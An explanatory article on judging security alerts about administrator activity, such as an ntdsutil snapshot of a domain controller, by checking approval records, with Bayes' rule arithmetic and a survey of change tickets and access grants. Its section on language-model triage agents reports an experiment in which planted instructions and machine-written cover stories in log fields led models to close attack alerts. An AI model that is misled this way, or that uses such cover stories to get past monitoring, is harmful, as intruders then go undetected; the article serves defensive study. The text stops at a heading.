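# Checking administrative activity against authorization records instead of plausibility

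## Administrative activity, alerts and what "authorized" means

Checking administrative activity against authorization records is a method for judging security alerts about actions that an administrator might take in ordinary work and an intruder might take with the same tools. Even when an innocent explanation fits the facts, the investigator looks for evidence that someone with the authority to do so approved this action by this person on this machine at this time.

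The decision falls to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's systems and investigates security alerts. An alert is a message that monitoring software sends when recorded activity matches a detection rule, such as "this program wrote a file with this name". Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation. Human analysts have long done this work, and vendors now sell investigation agents to do it with or for them. An investigation agent is a language model that uses tools to gather evidence on an alert and proposes or makes the triage decision.

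In lopes.id's *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (2026), a practitioner partly agrees with security writer Anton Chuvakin's argument that triage exists only because people cannot investigate everything, so agents could send every alert straight to investigation. The practitioner objects that deep investigation costs money, so someone still has to triage by setting, in a configuration file, how far the agent investigates which alerts.

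The workload explains the interest in agents. In the survey behind SANS Institute's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Lack of Enterprise-Wide Visibility* (2026), which drew 444 responses from practitioners, respondents complained of too many disconnected alerts and too little shared context to act on. In a parallel survey of 69 security executives, 24% named the lack of an enterprise-wide view as their biggest barrier, ahead of staffing. ITPro's *The perfect SOC* cites a report in which the security vendor ExtraHop puts triage and manual data gathering at 68% of an analyst's day. ExtraHop has an incentive to report a high number, but the complaint about workload is an old one.

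### Correct alerts about harmless work

Administrative tools can trigger alerts in which the rule worked and the activity was real, but nobody was attacking. A post on lopes.id calls this a *benign true positive*, a term borrowed from Filip Stojkovski. It differs from what the SOC calls a false positive, where the rule matched something it should not have and an engineer corrects the rule. The post gives an example from Amazon's cloud service, where a rule fires whenever someone logs in to a company's account as root, the user with unlimited rights. Root logins should be rare, so the rule is right, but it fires every week because one of the company's engineers habitually logs in as root for a job that an ordinary account could do.

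A SOC that silences the root login rule to avoid benign true positives also loses the alert it would get when an intruder logs in as root. But if it keeps the rule, analysts see dozens of harmless cases and come to assume the alert means nothing. The practitioner would rather change the environment so that nobody can log in as root without an approved request, which makes the alert rare again and worth reading.

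Root logins are one example of dual-use activity, which administrators and intruders both perform with the same tools. Other examples are running a command on a remote machine and copying a directory database. An intruder who relies on such actions is living off the land, which means using tools already present and trusted on the victim's systems. ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* repeats a figure from the security company Bitdefender that 84% of major attacks use these techniques. This is another vendor's figure, and it depends on which attacks count as major.

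*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes intrusions in which attackers used language-model agents to break into government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. According to the agency, these frameworks use the same techniques as earlier attacks but make them faster and more numerous.

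### An example: a snapshot of the directory database

Most companies that run Windows keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service. The servers that run it, called domain controllers, check passwords and decide who may log in where. Each holds a copy of the directory in a database file named ntds.dit. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious dump of ntds.dit using Shadow Copy with ntdsutil/vssadmin* (2026) notes that this file stores all Active Directory account information. That includes a hash of every user's password, a scrambled form from which an attacker can often recover the original.

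Windows locks the file while the server runs, so nobody can copy it directly. Microsoft's maintenance tool, ntdsutil, avoids the lock by making a snapshot of the disk as it was at one moment, from which an operator can copy the file.

In an invented case, an alert reaches a company's SOC at 02:14 on a Wednesday. The account adm-keller, which belongs to a backup engineer named Keller, has run ntdsutil on the domain controller DC-02 and made a snapshot of the Active Directory database.

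Keller could have several good reasons. She may be taking a backup before an upgrade, testing whether last month's backup restores, or preparing a new domain controller. The catalogue of attack tests *Find sigma rule* explains that ntdsutil's "install from media" function lets an administrator set up a further controller without copying the whole directory across the network.

In joint guidance on living off the land, CISA (2024) and its partner agencies describe how a state-sponsored group makes a shadow copy of the system drive, runs ntdsutil against it, and steals ntds.dit. The group can then use the password hashes in that file to take over the whole domain. If the file has been stolen, the agencies advise resetting the password of every user in the domain. If intruders may have reached the domain controller, they also advise two resets of krbtgt, the account whose key signs the domain's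 login tickets. Closing this alert wrongly is therefore far worse than spending an hour on it.

The detection rules cannot separate the two stories, because they test what happened on the machine. MITRE's *Active Directory Dumping via NTDSUtil* gives the logic in its barest form: alert if the program ntdsutil.exe creates a file named ntds.dit. Both Keller and the intruder satisfy it. People who write such rules know this, and list the harmless triggers next to the code:

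- detection.fyi's *Suspicious Usage Of Active Directory Diagnostic Tool (ntdsutil.exe)* lists the restoring of snapshots and legitimate administrative activity.
- Bencherchali (2022), in *Ntdsutil Abuse*, whose rule reads the database engine's own log events, names legitimate backups and shadow copies.
- Splunk's *Windows OS Credential Dumping with Ntdsutil Export NTDS* warns that administrators will quite possibly set the rule off while troubleshooting.

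Elastic's *NTDS Dump via Wbadmin*, a rule for another backup tool that can copy the same file, advises analysts to verify the user's identity and role and perhaps exclude known backup schedules. The first triage step in Datadog's *Suspicous ntdsutil usage* (the spelling is the vendor's) is to find out whether the use of ntdsutil is authorized, and the second is to cut the host off from the network if it is not. The instructions leave the customer to work out how to check authorization.

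### Four questions about one action

"Is this legitimate?" is too vague a question for an analyst or an agent, because it covers at least four narrower questions that require different evidence.

| Question | The answer is yes if | For the snapshot on DC-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it plausible? | A legitimate explanation can be imagined that fits what was observed | Backup engineers do make snapshots |
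| Is it typical? | The activity resembles what this account or machine has done before | Keller's account made similar snapshots in past months |
| Is it permitted? | The account's technical rights allowed the action | The account has administrator rights on DC-02 |
| Is it authorized? | Someone entitled to approve the action did approve it, for this actor, target, purpose and time | The head of infrastructure approved Keller's snapshot of DC-02 for that night |

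Activity can be plausible without being typical. Keller's job makes a snapshot easy to explain, but it would still be unusual if her account had never run ntdsutil and the company's backups came from a commercial product that does not use it. An analyst also has to decide whose history to check, since snapshots may be routine on DC-02 and new for Keller's account.

An action can be typical but not permitted. Suppose Keller changed teams in the spring and lost her administrator rights, while a scheduled script under her account kept starting ntdsutil every Wednesday. The attempt looks like every earlier one, but Windows refuses it because ntdsutil needs elevated privileges. In the original case the snapshot exists, so "permitted" adds little information, because whoever ran the command either had the rights or had found a way around them.

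An action can be permitted without being authorized. Suppose an intruder has stolen Keller's password and uses it to take a snapshot of the database, which contains every password hash in the company. Windows makes the snapshot because Keller's account has the necessary rights, so the action is permitted. It is also plausible. If Keller takes a snapshot on the first Wednesday of each month, and the intruder has read enough of the server's logs to pick that night, it is typical too. But it is not authorized, because nobody approved an intruder's copying the database.

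The missing approval does not prove an attack. Keller herself might take a snapshot at two in the morning to try out an idea, without asking anyone. That would be permitted and harmless but unauthorized, and her manager would want to know about it for reasons mostly unrelated to attackers. A yes to "authorized" also does not imply a yes to the other three questions. The first new domain controller in five years is highly atypical, but the right person may have approved it in a record that names the server and the hour.

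In computing, "authorization" usually means access control, the rules for what a system lets an account do. CISA uses it that way when it recommends "authentication and authorization controls" for all software. Access control is the third question. Here, *authorized* always refers to a decision by a person or body entitled to make it. The evidence for that decision is a record such as a change ticket, the entry in the IT service system that describes planned work. When no record confirms or contradicts authorization, the outcome is *unverified*, which does not mean benign.

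lopes.id draws nearly the same line in practice. When a colleague of the account's owner vouches for an action and a matching ticket exists, the SOC may close the alert. When the colleague vouches and nothing else turns up, the post treats the case as "a policy violation with a friendly explanation attached" and sends it to a human.

### What the joint guidance recommends

The ntdsutil case comes from *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, three other US bodies and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The agencies drew on their own incident response and on red-team assessments, in which a hired team attacks an organization with its consent. They report that defenders rarely detected CISA's red teams when those teams lived off the land.

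The agencies do not appear to have revised CISA's 2024 guidance. Its version history has a single entry, for 7 February 2024, and the Australian co-author's page gives 8 February 2024 as the date of both first publication and last update. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* reports on a newer CISA guide to decoys, which are realistic but fake systems placed where an intruder might look. The decoy guide supplements the 2024 guidance.

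The CISA guidance attributes defenders' difficulty in telling administrators from intruders partly to poor practice, namely default logging that omits the details needed to distinguish them and detection software that nobody has tuned. But the agencies say the difficulty persists even in organizations that follow best practice. Administrative tools carry valid signatures and familiar file hashes, which misleads defenders into thinking the tools are safe no matter who uses them. Service accounts and vulnerability scanners also perform highly privileged, suspicious-looking actions all day, which makes a few hostile commands hard to notice.

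Exceptions for administrative tools make the problem worse. PsExec is a Microsoft tool for running commands on other machines across a network, and administrators use it constantly, so organizations exempt it from their controls. CISA's red teams keep finding exemptions that are far too broad, which intruders use to move between machines unnoticed. Some administrators worry that security software will block their tools, so they ask for configurations that allow the tools everywhere. These exceptions let anyone use the tools because administrators often do. The guidance gives no counts for these findings, so the only evidence of how common they are is the agencies' experience, which is wide.

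The agencies' most relevant finding for authorization is that security staff work in isolation from IT teams and their operational workflows. In the invented case, the people who know why Keller was on DC-02 that night work in IT, and the reason would be recorded in an IT system. The analyst who has to decide the alert may have no access to those people or that system. The agencies also write that investigations in large organizations can take several months, while the intruder's access grows.

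Its main remedy is the behavioral baseline, a maintained description of normal activity that analysts or software compare with current activity. For privileged accounts, the baseline should cover the tools administrators typically use, the commands they execute, their active hours, the devices they touch and the order in which programs usually run. This is sensible advice, and it answers the second question. A baseline can show that adm-keller has done this before, but not whether anyone wanted it done tonight. It also flags approved jobs that have no precedent and misses intruders who imitate Keller's habits. If an intruder was already inside when the SOC measured "normal", the baseline includes the intruder's activity. The guidance itself mentions a victim whose domain controller was compromised by intruders with persistent, long-term access.

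The worked example on ntdsutil has the same limit. To give context to a snapshot, the agencies list logs of process creation with the full command line, file access, use of privileges, network traffic and logins. An analyst can use these together to establish which account ran what, where and when, and the login records help to judge whether the account's use "aligns with typical administrative behavior", but none of the logs records an approval. The guidance comes closest to authorization in its hardening advice, which recommends just-in-time access. Under this arrangement, an administrator holds elevated rights only for a specific need and a limited period. The agencies propose it to reduce the opportunity for abuse, but a system that grants rights this way can also keep a record, which an analyst can look up, of who received them, for how long and on whose approval.

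Baselines are useful. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two simultaneous red-team assessments whose results CISA published in August 2026. In one, the SOC of a water-sector organization isolated each affected workstation within 2 to 20 minutes. But it was catching phishing payloads, which are the attacker's own software and have no innocent use. When CISA's contacts inside the organization then gave the team a foothold to continue from, the team still compromised the domain with a stolen service account.

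*CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports that the other organization, in government services, detected nothing, and that CISA again put much of the blame on silos. Thousands of false positives from normal business operations buried the alerts that the red team caused. Analysts did eventually look at one of these alerts, which concerned a server for System Center Configuration Manager, Microsoft's tool for managing a company's Windows machines in bulk. CISA wants organizations to protect these servers as strictly as domain controllers. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), the staff could not identify the system's owner or its function, and marked the alert a false positive. They closed it without finding anyone who could have approved the activity.

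## Why a plausible explanation is not enough to close an alert

The analysts who marked the Configuration Manager alert a false positive had good odds of being right. Almost all alerts about administrative activity are harmless, so an analyst who closes every one of them will nearly always be right. An innocent explanation makes each closure feel better justified, but how much it adds depends on how often the same explanation would fit an alert caused by an attack.

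### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form it reads:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before the evidence × likelihood ratio

With E for the evidence, and P(attack | E) for the probability of an attack given that evidence, the same rule is:

P(attack | E) / P(benign | E) = [P(attack) / P(benign)] × [P(E | attack) / P(E | benign)]

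The left-hand side is the number of attacks for each benign alert among alerts that look like this one, which is what the analyst wants to know. The first term on the right, the prior odds, is how common attacks are among such alerts before anyone investigates. The last term, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the evidence turns up in attacks with how often it turns up in benign activity. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help distinguish them, because it is equally common in both. A ratio below 1 suggests the alert is benign, more strongly the closer it is to zero.

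The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 10,000 alerts about dual-use activity include 50 attacks, so the prior odds of an attack are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A plausible innocent story fits 95% of the benign alerts and 80% of the attacks. It fits so many attacks because the intruders are living off the land, using legitimate tools already on the system. A matching record, such as a change ticket naming the person, the machine and the time, exists for 70% of the benign alerts and 1% of the attacks. Some benign alerts have no record because administrators skip the paperwork, and a few attacks match one because the intruder happens to act during an approved job.

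A plausible story has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. It moves the odds of an attack from 1:199 to 1:236. The analyst learns almost nothing from it, because the probability of an attack only falls from 0.50% to 0.42%. A matching authorization record has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.70, or 1/70, and lowers the odds to 1:13,930.

A better explanation would not change this much. Even one that fitted every benign alert would have a ratio of 0.80, because it would still fit 80% of attacks. To be as strong evidence as the authorization record, it could fit no more than about 1.4% of attacks.

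People tend to forget the prior odds. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, gives the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is right 99% of the time. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, had already concluded from the same reasoning that the rate of false alarms limits what a security detection system can achieve. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the warning still applied and that the field was still unclear about what a low false alarm rate would be.

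### Two closure rules on the same 10,000 alerts

Suppose one SOC closes an alert whenever the activity has a plausible explanation, and another closes it only when there is a matching authorization record. The third row of the table applies the second rule to more capable attackers.

| Closure rule | Attacks closed | Attacks left open | Benign alerts closed | Benign alerts left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
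| A plausible story fits | 40 | 10 | 9,452 | 498 |
| A matching record exists | 0.5 | 49.5 | 6,965 | 2,985 |
| A matching record exists, and attackers can obtain one in 20% of cases | 10 | 40 | 6,965 | 2,985 |

The half attack is an average: the SOC that relies on records wrongly closes one attack in every two batches of this size.

Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because the first SOC closes more alerts. Comparing each SOC with random selection corrects for this. If the first SOC closed the same number of alerts at random, it would close about 47 attacks, seven more than it closes by reading the alerts and finding plausible explanations for them. The second SOC would close about 35 attacks at random, compared with half an attack when it checks records.

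The first SOC may never notice that anything is wrong. Its closures are correct 99.6% of the time, which looks like good judgment, but closing every alert unread would be correct 99.5% of the time. In Axelsson's example, ignoring the base rate makes people worry too much about a positive test, whereas here it leads analysts to credit their explanations for accuracy that comes mostly from the base rate.

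Failing to find an innocent explanation is more informative than finding one. Analysts can think of no innocent explanation in 20% of attacks but only 5% of benign alerts, so failing to think of one raises the odds of an attack to about 1 in 50. A missing authorization record is slightly weaker evidence. It raises the odds to about 1 in 60, so most people whose work has no record are still innocent.

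In the third row, attackers obtain a matching record in 20% of cases, perhaps by writing a ticket themselves or waiting for someone else's maintenance window. The likelihood ratio of a record rises from 1/70 to 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, and the SOC now closes alerts for 10 attacks. That is a quarter of what the plausibility rule lets through, but twenty times the earlier figure. The number of benign alerts left open stays the same, so the SOC's workload would not reveal that the check had become much worse. If attackers could obtain a match in 70% of cases, a match would not help distinguish attacks from benign activity. The method's strength therefore depends more on how hard it is for an intruder to get a matching record than on how many records the company keeps.

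### Language models as triage analysts

The 80% in the calculation is an assumption. An experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes close to measuring it for investigation agents by counting how often a language model judges an alert about an attack to be benign.

Canale built a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. It produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. Canale injected 26 types of attack into this traffic and labelled every event that belonged to one, so each verdict can be marked right or wrong. Several types are ordinary administrative actions with something missing from the approval. For example, an engineer uses break-glass access, which skips normal approval in an emergency, when there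 is no emergency. In other cases, a colleague approves a sensitive request seconds after it arrives, or someone submits a code change without a reviewer. The simulator also generates innocent look-alikes, such as break-glass access during a real incident, routine maintenance sessions and nightly backups.

Detection software first combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into one alert. The language model then receives that alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and context from the company's identity tables. For a person, the context includes role, team, usual working hours and on-call status. For a device, it shows whether the device is in the inventory. For a service, it lists the responsible team, the other services it usually calls and the outside traffic it may send. The on-call schedule and the inventory are standing records of who holds a role or what the company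 generally accepts, and none of this context shows that anyone approved a particular piece of work.

The model answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. A "benign" answer with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. Canale's instructions warn the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, list typical cases, and tell it to treat every field as untrusted data. They do not tell it to find an approval before answering "benign".

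Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more capable Gemini 4, on a simulated two-day period. The detection software alone produced 32.7 false positives a day, and the models cut this by about 90%, to 2.7 with flash-lite and 3.3 with Gemini 4. But of the 59 alerts in which the models could see part of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21.

One attack can raise several alerts, so closing one alert does not always lose the attack. Canale therefore also counts the attacks left with no open alert. The detection software had found 39 of the 73 attacks in the period. Flash-lite removed 17 of those 39 (44%) from the analysts' queue, and Gemini 4 removed 12 (31%).

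These counts give a rough likelihood ratio for the verdict "benign". Flash-lite gave that verdict, with enough confidence to close the alert, on about 92% of the false positives and 53% of the attack alerts, a ratio of 0.57. Gemini 4 did so on about 90% and 36%, a ratio of 0.40. Both models' verdicts are stronger evidence than the plausible story in the illustration, but much weaker than the authorization record, which has a ratio of 1/70. At these rates, Flash-lite would close 26 of the 50 attacks in the illustration, and Gemini 4 would close 18.

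When the models erred, they gave an innocent explanation for real events, many of which belonged to the attack. No answer cited an event that was missing from the alert, and all 169 verdicts were the same when Canale repeated the run.

More investigation and more caution each helped somewhat. Canale gave the models tools to look up recent events and context for any person or machine. This raised recall, the share of all attacks that still have an open alert, from 0.30 to 0.47 for flash-lite and from 0.37 to 0.41 for Gemini 4. It also raised false positives to 18.7 and 9.3 a day, respectively. In another variant, a fixed rule outside the model allowed a closure only if the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, the rule recovered 6 of the 17 erased attacks and added 4.6 false positives a day. The rule could help only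 so much because flash-lite's stated confidence was poor. Its Brier score, which measures the error of stated probabilities, was 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time.

Canale also removed the identity context (roles, hours and on-call duty) from flash-lite's input. Recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, or from 22 of the 73 attacks to about 15, with no change in false positives. So the context helped, at least for this model in this one comparison, but flash-lite had all of it when it dismissed 17 detected attacks.

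### Instructions and cover stories in the logs

An attacker can write some of the text that the model reads, such as a program's command line or the justification on an emergency access request. Canale tested two ways to exploit this.

The first was to add text ordering the model, for instance, to classify the alert as benign. Canale ran the same simulated attacks with and without the added text to isolate its effect on the verdict. The text rarely worked. Even with such text in every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed one case because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of it, and rated some cases as more suspicious than it did without the text.

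In the second test, another language model played the attacker. It wrote a cover story, an innocent explanation placed in fields the attacker controls. It received only the verdict and tried again if the alert stayed open.

| Triage model | Closed with no added text | Of the rest, closed after 1 attempt | After 4 attempts | After 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 attacks | 22% | 37% | 56% |
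| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 attacks | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

After eight attempts, flash-lite had closed 34 of the 46 attacks, including those it closed unprompted. The rule on confidence and risk reduced the attacker's success rate to 30% after eight attempts against flash-lite and to 8% after four attempts against Gemini 4.

The texts that succeeded misled the model without giving it orders. Some claimed that the reliability team, which keeps the company's services running, had approved the work. Others put a ticket number in a justification or made a command look like a routine health check. Canale's instruction to treat every field as data offers no protection here, because a cover story is false data rather than an order.

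Most attempts failed, and over 80% of them led the model to call the activity malicious. An attacker who had to practise on a live SOC would therefore trigger many malicious verdicts. But against Gemini 4, every success came on the first attempt, before any failures could have alerted defenders.

An attacker can write a cover story in one line of text, which raises the probability, in Bayes' rule, that an innocent explanation fits an attack. If all 50 attackers in the illustration supplied a good story, the plausibility rule would close the alerts for all 50 attacks. A plausible story would then be weak evidence of guilt, since it would fit 100% of the attacks and only 95% of the benign alerts. Under the rule that checks authorization records, a false ticket number doesn't help the attacker unless the ticket exists and covers the same person, machine and hour. Canale's model had no ticket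 system to check, so it could assess only whether the justification sounded right.

### Supplying context and requiring it

An agent connected to the ticket system can still close an alert that has no matching ticket. The identity-table comparison suggests that more context, including ticket records, would probably help, but a model that receives a record only as one more input can weigh it against everything else. It may close the alert because the engineer is on call, the hour is normal for her and the command resembles a health check. Those facts make an innocent explanation more plausible, but they don't show that anyone approved the activity.

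Requiring context means that an alert cannot close unless a particular fact is present. For Keller's snapshot, that fact would be an approval covering her account, DC-02 and that hour. A program outside the language model can check for the approval and keep the alert open if it finds none, however persuasive the agent's summary is. Canale's results directly support half of this argument by showing that models with context, but no requirement to find an approval, close alerts for many attacks. Canale also found that a complete pipeline missed far fewer attacks when a fixed policy decided in advance which alerts the model could close. That policy used risk scores and confidence, and Canale did not test a rule that requires a record of approval.

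The experiment has other limits. Its sole author wrote the attacks, the innocent look-alikes and the detection software. The data are synthetic, and the main triage results come from a single simulated period. More than half of the alerts in that period concerned attacks, whereas a real SOC might see one in hundreds, and a model could behave differently when almost all alerts are harmless. The cover-story test used 46 attacks for one model and, because the budget ran out, 28 for the other. Gemini 4's 17% is four attacks out of 24. The percentages therefore cannot be used to predict what another company would see.

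The direction of the result is more believable. The simulated company had complete logs and identity tables, which few real companies have, and the models still closed many attack alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on other data, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

### Whether the follow-up is worth its cost

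A SOC manager could accept this arithmetic and still reject the rule. Most alerts without a record are benign, and analysts would have to follow up 2,985 benign alerts to avoid dismissing 49.5 attacks. That is about sixty harmless alerts for each attack, and analysts who see that many in a row stop reading carefully, as they do with the weekly root login. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive because intruders are so rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

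*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) applies Axelsson's argument to dual-use commands and argues that extra false positives, sifted by human analysts, are better than missed attacks. This does not adequately answer the manager, whose objection is that there are no spare analysts.

Closing alerts on authorization records instead of plausibility requires 2,527 more follow-ups and keeps 39.5 more attacks open, or 64 follow-ups for each additional attack. Google Cloud puts a typical manual analysis at 30 minutes. At that rate, keeping each additional attack open takes 32 hours of work, or 42 hours if attackers can obtain a record in 20% of cases. That is little work to catch the theft of a directory database. Google also claims that its own agent cuts the 30 minutes to 60 seconds, which would reduce the work to about an hour. Google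 has a commercial interest in both figures, and the faster one helps only if the agent uses that minute to look for an approval, since composing another plausible explanation would only speed up closing alerts on plausibility.

The manager's objection is stronger when attacks are rarer. With 5 attacks in 10,000 alerts instead of 50, finding each additional attack takes about 630 follow-ups, or 317 hours. That effort could still be worthwhile for a copied directory database but wasted on a remote command on a test machine. A SOC can reasonably reserve the strict rule for actions whose misuse would do severe damage.

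Recording more of the innocent work can reduce the number of follow-ups without weakening the rule. The 2,985 follow-ups are needed because 30% of that work has no record. If IT staff recorded 90% of their work instead of 70%, only 995 benign alerts would remain, or about 14 follow-ups per additional attack. Recurring jobs are the obvious place to start, since one approval can cover every run.

Some SOCs will still have too few analysts to follow up every alert that lacks a record. Suppose a SOC has time for only 508 follow-ups, the number that the plausibility rule leaves. Under that rule, they would uncover 10 attacks. If the SOC instead closed alerts based on records and used plausibility only to rank the rest, starting with those that also lack an innocent explanation, the same number of follow-ups would uncover about 15 attacks, provided that having an innocent explanation and having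 a record are unrelated within each group. The remaining 2,527 alerts would stay unverified, and an analyst who later finds an intruder in the same account could go back to them.

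## The records that can show authorization, and what each one proves

The likelihood ratio of 1/70 in the worked example was based on a record that approved the specific work that triggered the alert. Most records a company keeps about its administrators and machines are weaker evidence because they describe people and tools in general.

A specific record, such as a change ticket or a time-limited access grant, approves a particular piece of work. A standing record, such as an asset inventory or an on-call schedule, lists what the company generally approves or who holds a role. It can show that a person is eligible to do a kind of work, or that the company accepts a tool, but not that anyone approved a particular act. If Keller was on call that Wednesday, the schedule explains why she was awake at 02:14, but not why she copied the directory database.

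Standing records are also consistent with an intruder using Keller's stolen password. The inventory lists DC-02 as a domain controller and the approved-tool list includes ntdsutil no matter who runs the command, so neither entry changes the likelihood that the activity is an attack. The on-call schedule is slightly better evidence, because an intruder who has not seen it will often act outside Keller's shifts.

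| Record | Kind | Who writes it, and when | Main fields | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change ticket | Specific | An engineer, usually before the work; an approver then accepts it | Task, machines, time window, steps, approver | Someone approved this work |
| Time-limited access grant | Specific | The access system, when it grants the rights | Account, rights, start and end, reason, approver | This account received these rights for this period |
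| Approved code change | Specific | Author and reviewer, before release | Exact version, lines changed, author, reviewer | A second person accepted this version |
| Deployment run | Specific | The deployment system, during the run | Version, target machines, times, who or what started it | This version ran on these machines |
| Penetration test notice | Specific | Client and testing firm, before the test | Targets, dates, permitted methods, contacts | The client asked these testers to attack these targets |
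| Asset inventory | Standing | IT staff or scanning software, continually | Machine name, address, software, owner | The company knows the machine and who runs it |
| Approved-tool list | Standing | IT or security staff, at intervals | Tool, version, permitted users and machines | The company accepts the tool |
| On-call schedule | Standing | Team leader, weeks ahead | Person, team, shift | This engineer was due to handle urgent problems |
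| Register of service accounts and automation | Standing | The account's owner, when creating it | Account, owner, purpose, machines, schedule | The account belongs to a known program |

### Change tickets

US federal agencies follow Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and many companies borrow from it. Control CM-3, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces from the catalogue's fifth revision, describes the process behind a change ticket. The organization decides which types of change need control, then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it with explicit attention to security and privacy, and documents the decision. It carries out the approved changes, keeps the records for a period it has chosen, and reviews the activity. In many organizations, a committee called a change advisory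 board reviews the proposals and decides on them.

Whether there should be a ticket for Keller's snapshot depends on which types of action the company puts under change control. A snapshot copies data without changing the server's configuration, so a company could reasonably leave snapshots out. Keller would then have had no reason to open a ticket, and an analyst would learn nothing from its absence. The SOC can require a ticket for this action only if the IT department also requires one. Otherwise, the IT department has to point the SOC to another record, such as the approved plan for a backup job.

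Tickets vary greatly in detail. A USENIX article describes an organization that began with simple slides explaining each change. It later used ticket reports with an execution plan, validation steps and a plan for undoing the work, and it held two technical reviews of each change instead of one. The execution plan is the most useful part for an investigator. A plan that lists an ntdsutil snapshot and the folder for the copy covers far fewer actions than a ticket that says "Maintenance on DC-02", which could describe almost anything an administrator does there.

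How much a ticket proves also depends on its type. A normal change gets its own review, so the approver has seen this task, these machines and this time window. A standard change is a routine procedure approved in advance. The engineer opens a ticket for each run, but nobody reviews the run separately. The advance approval is valid only for what the written procedure covers. Approval for a monthly snapshot of DC-02 to the backup server doesn't authorize a second snapshot the next day or a copy to Keller's laptop. An emergency change gets quick approval from one manager or a small group so that engineers can repair a failure. The engineer often writes the ticket after the repair, so an analyst checking at 02:14 may find no ticket and has to treat one written later that morning with more caution.

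A ticket describes what someone planned, so it can be genuine and still differ from what happened. Work slips to the following night, or a colleague takes over from the engineer on the ticket. Engineers who don't want to ask for approval again write "all domain controllers" as the target and a whole weekend as the window, so the ticket covers far more than the job needs. Some tickets stay open for months after the work has finished. An investigator who searches by machine name will also find drafts and requests alongside the approved tickets. An unapproved ticket shows only that somebody wanted to do the work.

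NIST adds an enhancement, CM-3(1), for systems whose failure would do severe harm. Under it, software notifies the approvers, flags proposals that have waited too long, and blocks the change until the approvals arrive. This works well when every change goes through a deployment system, but it does little to stop someone with administrator rights from logging in to a domain controller and typing commands. Another enhancement, CM-3(4), puts security representatives on the body that oversees changes, which would give the SOC contacts who know about planned work.

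### Time-limited access grants

Privileged access management software creates the grant record automatically when it gives an account access. The account name and times in that record are therefore more reliable than those in a ticket, where an engineer enters them in advance based on what they expect.

The record contains little about what the holder intended to do. Suppose the head of infrastructure gives Keller administrator rights on DC-02 from 01:00 to 05:00 so that she can replace an expired certificate. Her snapshot at 02:14 matches the account, machine and hours in the grant, but it copies every password hash in the company, which nobody approved. The grant technically permits the snapshot. To judge whether it was authorized, the investigator needs the stated reason for the grant, and engineers often enter only "maintenance".

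Some grants involve no human approver. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, which controls roles in an organization's cloud directory, an administrator who is "eligible" for a role can activate it when she needs it. The organization chooses for each role whether activation requires another person's approval or only a typed justification. It can also require a ticket number, but the product does not check the number against the ticket system. Two log entries that look alike can therefore differ greatly as evidence of authorization, so the investigator also has to know the role's settings.

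The most common problem with temporary access grants is that they last longer than the work requires. An engineer who needs twenty minutes asks for eight hours to avoid a second request, and approvers get used to agreeing. The grant then appears to cover any activity that triggers an alert in the remaining hours. Break-glass access also leaves a record, but it shows that someone skipped the normal approval, so it can't substitute for that approval.

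### Approved code changes and deployment runs

Many companies administer servers through scripts and configuration files instead of typed commands. An engineer proposes a change to a file, a colleague reviews it, and a deployment system runs the approved version on the servers.

An investigator needs the records of both the review and the run. The review record shows that a second person accepted the exact text of a script, but not when or where anyone would run it. The run record shows that some version started on DC-02 at 02:13, without showing whether anyone had reviewed that version. Both records include a version identifier, which the code system usually computes from the content of the files, so the investigator can tell whether the reviewed text and the executed text are the same. If that text contains the ntdsutil command that raised the alert, the records describe the action more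 closely than most tickets could.

Code review records are weaker evidence that the approver had the authority to approve. A reviewer normally judges whether code works, and another backup engineer can do that without having the authority to decide that the company should copy its directory database. A company can fix this by naming an owner for each sensitive script and releasing changes only after the owner accepts them.

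The review may also miss part of what runs. On some code-hosting systems, an approval stays valid after the author adds more lines, unless the company turns on a setting that cancels it. Scripts often take inputs when they start, such as the target server or the destination folder, which the reviewer never sees. When a deployment fails, an engineer may log in and finish the work by hand. The run record then ends with an error just before the unexplained commands begin.

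### Notices of penetration tests

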